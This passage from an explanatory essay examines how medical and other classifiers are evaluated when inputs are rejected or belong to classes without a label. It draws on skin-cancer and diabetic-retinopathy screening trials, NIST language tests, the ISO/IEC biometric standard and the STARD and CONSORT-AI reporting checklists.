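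The low scores came mainly from harder images of familiar conditions, rather than from missing labels. The median balanced accuracy of all entries was 68% on the part of the test built around an older collection from Vienna. It was 49% on images of the eight trained conditions from a Barcelona hospital, which Combalia and colleagues had chosen to reflect ordinary practice, and 42% when they added images of untrained conditions. The harder images therefore account for about 19 points of the 26-point drop and the untrained conditions for 7, though the 7 would be larger if every image had equal weight.

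### Algorithms and dermatologists

Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to classify images from the test, in batches of 30. The table shows the percentage of the images in each category that the dermatologists and the algorithms got right.

| Condition | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70 | 80 | 91 |
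| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65 | 31 | 62 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 43 | 44 | 83 |
| Mole | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| Benign keratosis | 48 | 37 | 43 |
| Dermatofibroma | 50 | 33 | 73 |
| Vascular lesion | 83 | 46 | 79 |
| Not in training | 26 | 6 | 1 |

Across the eight trained conditions, the top three algorithms were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the dermatologists. On untrained conditions, the dermatologists were right more often. A total over all the images would have hidden this, because the best algorithm averaged 19.0 correct out of each batch of 30, compared with 15.7 for the dermatologists.

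The dermatologists' 26% probably understates how well they recognize a scar or a patch of eczema. To get credit, they also had to remember that the condition was not one of the eight on the list, and they had practised only on training images, none of which showed an untrained condition. They worked from single photographs, while a dermatologist in a clinic can examine the patient and ask how long the mark has been there.

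### Benign conditions called cancer

The 25 best algorithms together labelled 11% of the untrained images "not trained", about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. They called 47% of them cancer and gave the rest the name of some other trained condition. The proportions varied with the kind of condition:

| Untrained condition | Called basal cell carcinoma | Called melanoma | Called any of the three cancers | Labelled "not trained" |
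|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 44% | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| Normal variants, such as dark patches | 13% | 31% | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 3% | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 28% | 6% | 39% | 11% |
| Infections | 12% | 7% | 30% | 14% |

Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour explains many of the errors, since scars and inflamed skin are pink, like most basal cell carcinomas. A clinic that relied on such an algorithm would perform many unnecessary biopsies.

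The opposite error, calling a cancer benign, was common among trained conditions. The same 25 algorithms classified about 19% of melanomas as benign lesions, usually moles. The test couldn't measure this error for untrained conditions because none of the five groups in the table contains a cancer. The algorithms might often classify a rare cancer as benign if it was missing from their training data.

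The "not trained" label was also unreliable when the algorithms used it. They applied it to 11% of the images showing conditions they had not trained on, and to 8% of squamous cell carcinomas, a condition they had trained on.

These algorithms date from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

### An eye-screening trial in ten primary care offices

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. A screening system photographs the retina and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Its *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

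*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which gives a result without a doctor reading the images. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten offices in the United States. Ordinary staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The system could return "detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality", so it did not have to classify every patient.

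When the system declined, the staff tried again, up to a total of three attempts. If that failed, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and made up to three more attempts. Of the patients with a reference diagnosis, 96.1% got a result. Among these patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system partly on this evidence. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference diagnosis, photographs by less experienced staff and a less selected group of patients.

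Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops before the system had usable images and could produce a result, so without the drops a clinic would get results for only about three quarters of its patients.

Like the skin algorithms, IDx-DR has no label for some of the conditions that patients have. The system reported diabetic retinopathy in five of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and in 13 of 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The other 19 results in these two groups were negative. A negative result was correct for a patient without retinopathy, but the patient might have thought it meant their eyes were healthy.

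### Counting the patients without usable images

After all attempts, the system still rejected the images of 33 patients who had a reference diagnosis. A certified photographer had also examined every patient with separate, better equipment, so Abràmoff and colleagues know that ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. The next table shows the results recalculated with the 33 left out, counted as positive, and counted as negative. Counting them as negative makes the ten with more than mild retinopathy missed cases.

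| Treatment of the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 / 198 = 87.4% | 556 / 621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as positive | 183 / 208 = 88.0% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as negative | 173 / 208 = 83.2% | 579 / 644 = 89.9% |

The first row differs slightly from the published figures, which come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited partway through.

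Sensitivity therefore ranges from 83.2% to 88.0%, and the low end is below the trial's target of 85%. The range is 4.8 points wide because 4.8% of the patients with the disease (10 of 208) had no usable images. The width equals this share for any screening system, so a reader can calculate both ends of the range from the share and the sensitivity among the other patients with the disease.

The higher figure is right if the clinic refers every patient without a usable image and they all attend, and the lower figure is right if it sends them home. A patient who gets a referral but can't take the day off to attend still counts as positive in the table, although in practice the case is missed.

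Another 40 patients completed the trial but had no reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming that the system was wrong about all of them, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7%. That figure implies about 16 more missed cases. Also counting as missed the ten patients who had the disease but no usable images would lower sensitivity to about 77%. The system is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40, but the calculation shows how much the missing patients could change the result.

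### Who the trial left out

Together, the 33 and the 40 make up 8% of the 892 patients who completed the trial. Some groups are over-represented among these 73 patients, as their counts show:

| Group | Left out of the accuracy figures |
|---|---|
| Cloudy lens, or a lens that nobody could grade | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 (5%) |
| Aged 65 or over | 35 of 288 (12%) |
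| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6%) |
| Black | 34 of 265 (13%) |
| White | 34 of 557 (6%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the 73 patients left out differed significantly from the others in lens status but not in mean age or race. However, the gaps between older and younger patients and between Black and white patients are each about three standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. The counts don't explain these gaps. Cataracts become more common with age, and a single office with a poor photographer and many Black patients could account for much of the racial gap. The 73 also include patients whose reference diagnosis was missing, a problem the system didn't cause.

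Among patients who got a result in the trial, age, race and lens status had no significant effect on sensitivity. But patients with a cloudy or ungradable lens were about six times as likely as the others to be missing from that calculation. As with the message classifier, equal accuracy among patients who got a result is not evidence that the system is fair to patients without one.

The images in the ISIC contest aren't labeled by skin tone or ethnicity, so nobody can calculate whether false alarms of cancer were more common in some groups.

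### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses in Thailand used Google's retinopathy system. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients.

The system was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

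Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they had to send away patients whose eyes looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs so the system would accept them.

Before the new system, as Beede and colleagues describe, nurses sent photographs to a distant eye specialist, who decided whether the patient needed an examination. The answer usually took one to two weeks for photographs that looked normal, but only patients whom the specialist referred had to travel. With the new system, most patients got a faster answer, but those with rejected photographs had to travel before any specialist had looked at their images.

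*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a change the researchers made to the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review the images the system rejected alongside the patient's medical records, whereas previously a rejection had led automatically to a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the classifier.

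Suppose a system rejects the images of a fifth of patients, whether or not they have the disease, and performs on the rest as IDx-DR did in the American trial. Its sensitivity would be 90% if every rejected patient had an examination and 70% if none did. If the clinic referred every rejected patient, 200 of every 1,000 patients without the disease would travel for an examination because of a poor photograph and another 84 because of a false alarm, so better photographs would prevent more unnecessary journeys than better diagnosis could.

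The Thai study can't provide the actual figures. Beede and colleagues aimed to learn how the system affected nurses and patients, not to measure its sensitivity. The number of rejected patients also can't be read from a count of rejected images, since a nurse may photograph the same eye several times.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, a larger prospective study in Thailand, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred, but that figure combines those with signs of disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images, so it can't be used to calculate how many were referred only because of an unreadable image.

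### Later trials and wider use

Systems of this kind are now in routine use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a March 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics have adopted IDx-DR. This figure does not measure how many patients in those clinics get a usable result.

The share of unusable photographs can vary greatly with who takes them. In a study described by the medical news outlet MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs were ungradable at primary care sites, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% at specialty clinics with a trained photographer. If a system got no usable image from 42.5% of patients with retinopathy and caught 87.4% of the others, its overall sensitivity would be between 50% and 93%, depending on what happened to the patients it couldn't assess. With 14.5%, the range would be 75% to 89%. Staff in the American trial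 reached 96.1% with a protocol that included repeated attempts and drops, so a clinic with less time probably wouldn't match it.

Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England, which found that automated systems could replace the first human reader at reasonable cost. People would still assess every case the system flagged and a random 10% of the negatives. The random sample would catch some missed disease and let the programme estimate the total. If readers found disease in 5 of 1,000 sampled negatives, the programme could estimate that the system had missed about 50 cases among all 10,000 negatives. It could check rejected images in the same way.

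*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three prospective trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The trials compared the system with the judgement of several experts at a reading centre. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. The maker of IDx-DR paid for the 2018 trial, but an outside firm held the system and its results until the data were final, which limited the maker's ability to influence them.

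### Few sites, missing diagnoses and new cameras

Prospective studies include patients whom a curated test set would leave out, but their patient counts can make them look more informative than they are. The 2018 trial had 892 patients but only ten offices, and the Thai field study had 11 clinics. Lighting, staff and internet connections vary between clinics, so for questions about image quality, ten offices provide little more than ten observations. Adding patients at the same offices would narrow the margin of error for those offices, but it would not show how well the classifier would work at another office.

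Missing diagnoses are harder to fix. The calculation for the 33 patients was possible only because everyone in the trial was also supposed to be examined with better equipment. Ordinary clinics do no such second examination. If a patient with a rejected photograph never reaches the specialist, nobody learns whether they had the disease, and patients who attend may differ from those who don't. Researchers can then report a range, as above, but not a single sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai accuracy study, lists better attendance after an immediate referral among the benefits that the study left unproven. That benefit matters most for patients with unreadable photographs, who have no diagnosis until they attend.

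Equipment also changes faster than the evidence about it. LumineticsGo, the successor to IDx-DR, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. Its pictures have less contrast and cover less of the retina, so the sensitivity and share of usable images measured in 2018 could not be assumed to apply. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* therefore reports a new trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. A cheaper camera may bring screening to clinics that had none, so more people could receive a diagnosis even if the share of usable images were somewhat lower. Checking this requires counting everyone the clinics tried to screen, including those whose photographs the system rejected.

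## What reporting rules require, and what papers report

Readers can calculate a range for the sensitivity in the 2018 eye-screening trial because Abràmoff and colleagues published how many patients had no usable images. Contest organizers, standards bodies and medical researchers have written rules that require or encourage evaluators to publish such counts. These rules cover inputs that get no result much more thoroughly than classes that have no label.

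### Language recognition contests

NIST, the US standards agency, has run a series of public tests of programs that identify the language spoken in a recording. It publishes the target languages and the scoring rules in advance. In 2005, the primary score covered only recordings in the target languages, so it did not measure how programs handled other languages.

NIST's plan for 2007 added a separate score for languages outside the target set. In each trial, a program received a recording and the name of one target language, and had to decide whether the speaker was using that language. The general test had 14 target languages. In the closed-set condition, every recording was in one of the 14. In the open-set condition, some recordings were in other languages. The organizers kept these languages secret and supplied no training data for them.

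The main measure was an average cost. In the open-set condition, with the error rates averaged over languages, it works out as

cost = 0.5 × share of target-language recordings missed + 0.3 × false alarm rate on the other listed languages + 0.2 × false alarm rate on unlisted languages

In the closed-set condition, the second weight is 0.5 and the third is zero. Suppose a program misses 10% of the recordings in a target language and has false alarm rates of 4% on the other listed languages and 20% on unlisted ones. Its cost is 0.07 in the closed-set condition and 0.102 in the open-set condition.

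The last weight is always 0.2, so doubling the number of recordings in the same unlisted languages does not change the expected cost. The weight is still an assumption, but as with overall accuracy, readers can recalculate the cost for another mix if the organizers publish the three error rates.

The 2007 plan also requires participants to submit a decision for every recording and every target language in any test they enter, so they cannot raise their scores by skipping difficult recordings. They must name one system as their primary entry and disclose all their training data.

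In its 2015 contest, NIST divided 20 target languages into clusters and scored each recording only against the other languages in its cluster, so confusions between clusters did not count. In another NIST challenge, programs could answer "out-of-set", and the main score was the percentage of all recordings labeled correctly. That score depends on the share of recordings in unlisted languages, although the organizers also planned to examine closed-set accuracy.

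The words "closed" and "open" don't always refer to the languages in a test. TidyLang's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 challenge, has a closed and an open condition, both with the same two tasks. In one task, programs identify which of 35 languages from the training data is being spoken. In the other, they compare speech in 40 unseen languages with sample recordings. The first task therefore measures closed-set accuracy in both conditions.

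### Biometric systems

A biometric system compares a face, fingerprint or other physical trait with stored records. When it searches a database to identify someone, each enrolled person is like a seen class, and a person who is not enrolled is like an input from an unseen class. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) sets rules for testing such systems.

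Clause 8.5.2 requires identification tests to include people who are not enrolled. Clause 8.5.3 allows testers to create these cases from stored data by removing one person's record, searching for that person among the rest, and repeating this for everyone. Miller and colleagues used the same idea when they removed the correct name from a list of image classes.

Under clause 12.7, testers must report how often the system wrongly returns a name for a stranger, how often it fails to find an enrolled person, and how many people are in the database. Closed-set results are optional and do not meet the standard on their own.

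The size of the database matters because every added record is another chance of a false match. If a comparison with one wrong record produces a match with probability m, a search of N records returns at least one false match with probability of about

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

If m is 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 1% for a database of 1,000 people and 63% for one of 100,000. Clause 9.6.7 states that comparisons involving the same person may be correlated, so testers must check the approximation against their data before using it.

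The standard also distinguishes two ways a system can fail to give a result. A *failure to enrol* occurs when the system cannot create a usable record for someone, and a *failure to acquire* occurs when it cannot get a usable sample in a later attempt. Clause 9.3.1.4 excludes failures to acquire from the comparison algorithm's error rates but includes them in the whole system's error rates.

For a system that checks whether people are who they claim to be, clause 9.5.5 gives a formula that combines all three kinds of failure:

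generalized false reject rate = E + (1 − E) × A + (1 − E) × (1 − A) × M

Here E is the share of people the system cannot enrol, A is the share of attempts without a usable sample, and M is the share of completed comparisons in which the system fails to match a person with their own record. Suppose one system has an E of 1%, an A of 1% and an M of 3%, while a second has an E of 5%, an A of 4% and an M of 1%. The second makes a third as many errors in completed comparisons, but it turns away 9.7% of genuine users, compared with 4.9% for the first.

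ISO/IEC recommends the combined rate for comparing systems with different failure rates but does not require it. Since testers must report both failure rates, or state that one is unknown, readers can usually calculate the combined rate.

The standard is weaker on reporting results by demographic group. Testers must describe the age, gender and other demographics of the people tested and explain any exclusions, but clause 12.8.1 says only that reporting error rates for separate groups "can be useful". A tester could therefore comply without disclosing that nearly all failures to enrol occurred among older people.

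### Medical studies

*STARD 2015* is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, whether or not they involve a classifier. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of nearly all the checklist's 30 items. Item 15 covers how researchers handled indeterminate test results, which would include "insufficient quality" from the eye-screening system. Item 16 covers how they handled missing data, and item 19 is a diagram of how participants moved through the study.

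Item 21b comes closest to covering unseen classes. It requires researchers to report the distribution of alternative diagnoses among people without the disease in question. In a study of skin cancer, a list of those diagnoses would show whether the classifier was tested on scars, eczema and infections. However, the item doesn't require researchers to say which of those diagnoses the classifier had a label for.

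Randomized trials have their own checklist, CONSORT, and Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, published an extension called CONSORT-AI. Several of its 14 added items concern the data that go into the system:

- Item 4a(ii) asks for the criteria by which researchers included or excluded input data, such as a minimum image resolution.
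- Item 5(ii) asks how they acquired and selected the data.
- Item 5(iii) asks how they assessed and handled inputs that were poor or unavailable.

The experts who drew up the list initially rejected item 5(iii) because only 77% voted for it, short of the required 80%. A revised version received 97%. According to the explanation that accompanies the item, papers should report the amount of missing data and any effect on patients' care. They should report the same information for the comparison group, since a radiologist may also be unable to read a poor scan.

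Where a rejected scan appears in the report depends on whether staff rejected it before or after randomization. A rejection before randomization is a matter of eligibility, under item 4a(ii). If staff reject the scan afterwards, the patient counts as an exclusion from the analysis, and under item 13b of the general CONSORT checklist the report should give the number of exclusions and the reasons. That number therefore doesn't include patients whose scans staff rejected before randomization.

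Under item 19, investigators should report an analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did not do one. Liu and colleagues define a performance error broadly enough to include a failure to produce any output, but they let investigators decide what counts. Investigators in two trials of the same system could therefore treat its refusals differently and still follow the guideline.

CONSORT-AI item 5(v) requires trial reports to specify the system's outputs, but no item requires them to list the conditions for which the system has no label. A reader who has the outputs and the list of diagnoses from STARD item 21b can work out which diagnoses had no label and calculate class coverage.

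The companion guideline for trial protocols, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, recommends that researchers set any minimum requirements for input data before the trial starts. This makes it harder to drop inconvenient images after seeing the results.

Researchers have also extended STARD for studies that use AI. The new version, STARD-AI, dates from September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the added items make the checklist longer, which may discourage people from using it. Another guideline, TRIPOD+AI, covers how developers built and internally validated a model, according to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening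 Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*.

### What published studies disclose

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The typical trial satisfied 90% of the full checklist, but compliance was lower for the items on excluded inputs. Stahl and colleagues checked 114 diagnostic accuracy studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019, most of which did not involve artificial intelligence. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* covers 49 studies of remote diagnosis from close-up photographs of skin.

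| Survey | What the reviewers looked for | Studies that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Martindale and colleagues | Criteria for including or excluding input data | 74% of 65 |
| Martindale and colleagues | Handling of poor or unavailable input data | 63% of 65 |
| Stahl and colleagues | Handling of indeterminate results | 11 of 114 (10%) |
| Stahl and colleagues | Handling of missing data | 30 of 114 (26%) |
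| *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* | Number of images excluded for poor quality | 6 of 49 (12%) |

Part of the gap between the first two surveys comes from how the reviewers scored studies that didn't mention poor data or indeterminate results. Martindale and colleagues counted "not applicable" as meeting the requirement, so fewer than 63% of the trials may have described how they handled poor data. Stahl and colleagues gave a point only for an adequate description, so a study that didn't mention indeterminate results because it had none would have received no point. The true share of studies that disclosed what they should have is therefore probably below 63% in the first survey and above 10% in the second.

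*European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. The average number of items reported rose from 15.1 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019, and the share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 21% to 50%. But the number of studies that explained how they handled indeterminate results went from 7 of 42 to 4 of 72. These counts show no sign of improvement, though they are too small to establish a decline.

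Surveys differ on how often studies report adequate eligibility criteria, probably by more than the studies themselves differ. Stahl and colleagues found adequate criteria in 60% of their studies. *Has the quality of reporting improved* found them in 83% of studies from the journal *Radiology* (55 of 66), and *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found them in 97% of ultrasound studies (72 of 74). Reviewers may judge adequacy differently, so a difference between two surveys isn't good evidence that one field reports better than another.

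Reviews of classifier studies found more basic gaps. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* identified 100 papers but could combine the results of only 48, because many did not give the necessary counts of right and wrong answers. When a system had several output classes, the reviewers merged them into "disease" and "no disease", which also hides any class missing from the system's outputs. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* had complete counts for 18 of 27 studies and found that exclusion criteria were often poorly described.

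Answer rates by group are usually impossible to calculate because researchers have not recorded the groups. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviewed 27 studies of systems that detect a swelling of the optic nerve. Only three had formally collected data on ethnicity, and one of those did not report how many people belonged to each group.

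None of these surveys counted how many studies disclosed which classes their classifier had no label for. The checklists they used don't require studies to disclose this, so a study could score 100% without doing so.

### A model disclosure for one restricted result

Suppose a help line tests a program that identifies the language of written messages. The program has labels for 20 languages and declines to label a message when its confidence is below 0.8. In one month, people send 2,000 messages in 29 languages.

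| Language of the message | Messages | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five common supported languages | 1,400 | 1,300 | 30 | 70 |
| The other 15 supported languages | 300 | 153 | 27 | 120 |
| Nine unsupported languages | 300 | 0 | 120 | 180 |

The developer wants to advertise an accuracy of 96.2%, the share of correct answers among the 1,510 answered messages in supported languages. The disclosure below would let readers interpret that figure. Its last column links each part to an existing rule or marks it as a new proposal.

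| What to disclose | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, and when the evaluator chose it | Accuracy among all answered messages, chosen before the test | CONSORT item 6a; NIST 2007 plan, section 3.2 |
| Inputs removed, with numbers and reasons | 300 messages in unsupported languages, and 190 others that the program declined | CONSORT item 13b; ISO/IEC clause 12.1 |
| Classes removed, by name | The nine unsupported languages | New proposal |
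| Candidate label set | The 20 supported languages, by name, with a note that the help line uses the same list | CONSORT-AI item 5(v); for the number only, ISO/IEC clause 12.7 |
| Restricted and unrestricted scores | 96.2% and 89.1% | NIST 2007 plan, section 3.2 |
| Answer rate for each group | 95%, 60% and 40% | New proposal; ISO/IEC clause 12.4 requires an overall failure rate |
| How the evaluator chose the unseen classes | Every unsupported language that appeared during the month | New proposal |
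| How the evaluator chose the threshold | 0.8, based on an earlier month's messages | STARD item 12; ISO/IEC clause 12.1 |
| Known exposure in pretraining | The pretraining text includes six of the nine unsupported languages | New proposal; NIST 2007 plan, section 4.1, requires disclosure of training data |

The unrestricted score of 89.1% is the share of all 1,630 answered messages that got a right answer. Speakers of the five common languages get a right answer to 93% of their messages, compared with 51% for speakers of the other 15 languages, a difference that neither score shows.

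Evaluators should publish the counts as well as the rates, because rates for small groups can be misleading. By a rule in Annex B of the ISO/IEC standard, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n. If the program answered only 20 messages in some language and got them all right, its error rate there could still be as high as about 15%.

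The entry on pretraining will probably be the hardest to complete, because developers who build on someone else's model may not know what data it was trained on. If they don't know, they should say so. Reporting the model's version at least lets others look for the answer later, but Martindale and colleagues found that only 20% of trials met the requirement to report the version.

Some of the information to be disclosed is hard to collect. To fill in the third row of the first table, the help line needs people who can recognize the nine unsupported languages. If it can't find them, it can still report how many messages nobody could identify.

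### Choosing among many figures

An evaluator who calculates many scores can highlight the best one. In the 2007 language contest, each of the six tests produced six main scores, one for each combination of three recording lengths and two conditions. A participant who entered all six tests had up to 36 main scores to choose from. The 2005 plan defined a narrower primary condition, but it excluded unlisted languages.

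The usual remedy is to name the main measure before the test. Under CONSORT, researchers should report the outcomes they defined in advance (item 6a), any later changes and the reasons for them (item 6b), and which analyses were planned and which were exploratory (item 18). If the help line's developer names accuracy among all answered messages as the main measure in advance, readers will notice a later switch from 89.1% to 96.2%.

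Readers can check whether researchers chose the measure in advance only if they can see the original plan. A statement in the finished paper is much weaker evidence than a dated plan. Martindale and colleagues found that 31% of the AI trials said where to find the full protocol, as required. Stahl and colleagues found that 25 of the 114 radiology studies said where to find a protocol, and only one study gave a registration number.

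Naming a measure in advance also works less well on public test sets. Participants in the 2007 contest could not listen to or experiment with the test recordings before submitting their results, but a developer who uses a public image collection can run every measure privately and then present the best one as if it had been chosen in advance. A secret test set or an independent tester gives better protection against this.

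Even a measure chosen in advance can make a classifier look better than it is. The developer could commit a year ahead to the measure that gave 96.2%, and it would still leave out everyone who writes in an unsupported language. Developers should choose a measure based on how people will use the classifier. Clause 12.2 of the ISO/IEC standard takes this approach by discouraging single-number summaries, such as the area under the ROC curve, and requiring any overall figure to reflect practical matters such as the consequences of errors.

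Suppose a wrong answer costs the help line £5 and a declined message costs £1. The 177 wrong answers and 370 refusals in the month cost £1,255, or 63p per message. If the evaluator leaves out the unsupported languages, the cost appears to be only 28p per message. The help line pays for every message it receives, so the average cost across all messages is the more useful main measure.

Publishing fewer figures wouldn't prevent a flattering choice, because a developer could publish only the 96.2% and readers couldn't tell that it was the flattering figure. With the counts of right, wrong and declined messages for each group, anyone can calculate the other scores and see what the developer left out. The better rule is therefore to name one main measure in advance, put it first in the results, and publish the counts alongside it.
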